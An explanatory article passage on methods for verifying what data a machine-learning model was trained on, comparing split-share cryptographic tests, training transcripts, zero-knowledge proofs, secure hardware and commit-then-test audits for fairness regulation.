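The test made no mistakes when the required share of women in the census data was 0% or 100%, but few regulators will ask for either. When the required share was 50%, it rejected 87% of the compliant models and 95% of the non-compliant ones, so a rejection is almost no evidence that a model is non-compliant.

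In the cryptographic test, the company splits every number in its data into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers, which different organisations run. The shares satisfy

x = x₁ + x₂ (mod Q)

where x is the original number, x₁ and x₂ are the shares, and "mod Q" means that counting starts again from 0 on reaching Q. Say Q is 100, and 1 stands for a woman and 0 for a man. The company might split the 1 in one record into 37 and 64, and the 0 in another into 82 and 18. The first server adds its shares, 37 and 82, and gets 119, which counts as 19. The second adds 64 and 18 and gets 82. The two totals make 101, which counts as 1, so the records describe one woman, and neither server knows which record is hers.

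The servers then train the model on the shares in a similar way, which proves the second claim. The method makes no errors as long as both servers follow the protocol and don't pool their shares. Counting used almost no resources. Training each of three small networks took 18 to 35 minutes and required transferring 229 to 1,438 gigabytes.

Duddu and colleagues suggest running the faster test first and letting rejected companies appeal to the cryptographic one. Every compliant company would eventually pass, but in the census experiment, 87% of them would have to appeal when the required share of women was 50%. The verifier could instead set the faster test to reject only 5% of compliant models, then spot-check the models that pass. In the same experiment, 77% of non-compliant models would pass this first round, leaving the spot checks to catch them.

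### Keeping a transcript of training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method for showing that a model was trained on a particular dataset. It works on much larger models, but the verifier has to see the data. The verifier can then check claims about the dataset's contents by counting.

1. Before training, the company hashes every record and combines the hashes into one number. That number fixes the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the records.
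2. During training, the company saves the weights at regular intervals. These saved versions are called checkpoints.
3. Afterwards, it gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint remembers the records that the company says it had just used.
5. The verifier retrains the model between a few of the checkpoints and compares the weights.

The first step prevents the company from training a model and later presenting a more respectable dataset as the one it used. If the company changes one character in one record, the whole order of the training data changes, and the checkpoints no longer match it.

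The fourth step relies on the fact that a model fits its most recent training records unusually well and then gradually forgets them. The researchers measure this as

M = (average error on unused records) − (error on this record)

If the model's average error on unused text is 3.20 and its error on a record is 3.05, M is 0.15. For a record that the company used, M should jump at the next checkpoint.

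Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion. The new tests used 1% of the records and 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Retraining takes additional computing, and the verifier needs suitable hardware for it.

The paper presents the method as a set of practical tests without a guarantee. The method would miss a modest amount of undisclosed data if the company added it during only a few stretches of training. This matters for bias because a few records can determine how a model treats a small group, such as the young people in Rotterdam's file. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. To keep the data confidential, the company and the verifier could run the checks on an isolated cluster that both trust.

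### Whether a company could swap records afterwards

Retraining seldom reproduces a model's weights exactly, because computers round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences. Some researchers feared that a company could exploit this tolerance by claiming to have used other records that change the weights in almost the same way. It could then deny having trained on a particular person's data, or on one notorious branch's loans.

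Passing off substituted records as the original training data now looks harder than earlier researchers feared. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the differences that substituted records leave with ordinary rounding noise, which earlier work had largely not done. These differences were often several orders of magnitude larger than the noise, so a verifier who tolerates only the usual noise would notice them. Other researchers would tolerate no difference at all, but Suliman and colleagues consider that unrealistic unless the verifier has the original hardware and software.

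Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, support the reply with mathematics. Under certain assumptions, and for a small enough tolerance, the volume of possible records that could pass as a substitute for a given one shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where ε is the verifier's tolerance, d is the number of features in a record, and r depends on the model and is 2 for linear regression. With 20 features, making the tolerance ten times stricter cuts this bound by a factor of a billion. Any substitute would also tend to look odd beside real records.

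These results are reassuring about the known methods but don't rule out better ones. The calculation gives the chance of drawing a substitute at random, but a dishonest company would search for one. The verifier also needs to see the records, or a proof about them, to notice that they look odd.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, have different colours. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers your friend is convinced, but still doesn't know which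 ball is red.

To prove a fact about training, the company writes the calculation as a long list of equations between numbers it has committed to. The verifier sets random challenges, which the company would almost certainly fail if any equation were false.

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, did this for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and is popular in finance. Two of the five researchers work for JPMorgan. The company proves that it knows a dataset D and a model M for which

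C₁ = Com(D; ρ),  C₂ = Com(M; r)  and  M = Train(D)

where Com is the commitment procedure, ρ and r are the random digits, and C₁ and C₂ are the published strings. In other words, the data in the first envelope, put through the agreed training procedure, give the model in the second.

The proof starts from the finished trees instead of repeating the training. It establishes that every question in the trees was the best one available and that their outputs follow from the records. On a dataset of about 30,000 credit card customers, with 100 trees, the proof took 22 minutes over a fast local network and 38 over a slower one, and the two sides exchanged 61 gigabytes. That seems practical for a yearly audit of a credit model. However, the proof convinces only the verifier who takes part, so a regulator couldn't publish it for others to check.

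The company can prove the first claim about the same committed data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a design in which the company first proves that it trained the model on that data, then answers an audit question, which can be any agreed calculation on the data and the weights. The verifier learns the answer and the model's architecture. For the student lender, the question could be what share of group B's accounts are labeled "bad".

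Proving how a neural network was trained is harder because training takes so many steps. *zkDL* (2023) reports that proving each step takes less than a second for a network with 10 million parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, quote 882 seconds per step for a system called Kaizen, on a different network of about the same size. Over 10,000 steps, zkDL would need less than three hours and Kaizen 102 days. Many language models have thousands of times as many parameters as these networks.

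In Liang and colleagues' own system, which handles models with up to 13 billion parameters, the company commits to a model, the auditor picks some texts, and the company proves how well the model predicts them. The auditor could use this to compare the model's errors on texts about two groups, but would learn nothing about the training data, even though the paper's full title includes the phrase "proof of training". Proving the result for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with the largest. These times are sums of separate measurements for parts of the calculation.

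*ZKPROV* (2025) links a language model's answers to a dataset that an authority has certified, without proving every training step. This requires less computation, but the verifier must take more on trust.

### Secure hardware

A company can avoid most of this overhead by running ordinary training code inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that the computer's other software can't read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches that of a program the verifier has already examined. If that program counts the groups, trains the model and signs the count together with hashes of the data and the model, the signed output covers both claims.

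*PAL*M* (2026) applies this approach to large generative models and can attest to properties of a dataset such as its mix of attributes. Older hardware protects only the main processor, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that training a large model entirely inside this protected environment is often impractical. Its design runs the heavy calculations on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) and repeats a random selection of them inside the protected environment. Newer equipment also protects GPUs and the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

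The choice between hardware and cryptographic proofs depends mainly on whom the verifier is willing to trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only the cryptography, and hardware when they are willing to trust its maker.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What the verifier has to trust | Models handled by 2026 |
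|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage test (Duddu and colleagues) | Whether a group's share is close to the required figure | For the cryptographic stage, that the two servers don't collude | Small networks |
| Training transcript (Choi and colleagues) | All the data, the weights and the training history | Statistical tests that can miss small additions | Up to 1 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That the committed data produced the committed model, plus the answers to agreed questions | The cryptography and the software | 100 decision trees, or networks of about 10 million parameters |
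| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | The model's score on chosen texts | The cryptography and the software | Up to 13 billion parameters, by estimate |
| Secure hardware | Whatever the approved program reports | The chip, its manufacturer and the program | Large generative models |

### Why the company has to commit first

A company can also prove how its model performs on test cases, but the value of that proof depends on when the company learns what the cases are. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a company that knows them in advance can earn a valid certificate for a model that behaves very differently on new people.

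The proposed remedy is to fix the order of the steps. The company first commits to its model, and to its training data if the audit covers it. The auditor then draws the test cases, and the company proves its results on them. Because the auditor chooses the cases after the company has committed, the company can't tailor the model or the data to them. The next audit needs fresh cases because the company has already seen these.

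Even then, the proof covers only the cases in the test. Suppose the lender proves that its model approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 52 of 100 from group B. The counts are certain, but with so few people, the gap among all applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 22 points in group A's favour to 6 points in group B's. Luck and colleagues calculate how many cases an auditor needs to judge a model's overall error rate. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most

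2e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the number of fresh cases and δ is the margin the auditor allows for chance. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.07%. If the rules permit an error rate of 5%, the auditor accepts an observed rate of up to 7% and can then be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9%. The calculation assumes that the cases come from the population the lender actually serves.

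The lender could still switch models after the audit. It can rule this out by sending each applicant a proof that the committed model produced their score, although the proof wouldn't show whether a loan officer had overridden the score.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the student lender proves that its training records produced the model it uses, and that 12% of those records describe members of group B. Both proofs would still be valid if its staff had wrongly labelled some of the group B borrowers "bad". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a system can prove a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. A credit bureau could sign its records so that the lender could prove it hadn't altered them, but the bureau's own mistakes would remain. To find wrong labels, someone still has to compare them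 with another source.

The verifier also has to choose the right figure to ask for. The lender could validly prove that group B's share of its data matches the group's share of the country's adults, even if the group's share of its applicants is much higher. Duddu and colleagues add that judging fairness requires a separate evaluation of the model's predictions.

These proofs also don't show that the data caused a gap in approvals. To show that, somebody has to change the data and retrain the model, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital's labels. Attestation could make such an experiment possible without disclosure. The lender would commit to a second file that leaves out a suspect branch's loans, prove that the same procedure produced a second model from that file, and prove both models' approval rates on the same new applicants. A credit model made of 100 decision trees is small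 enough for this. But the auditor would first need a reason to suspect that branch, and the evidence is usually in the files the lender keeps private.
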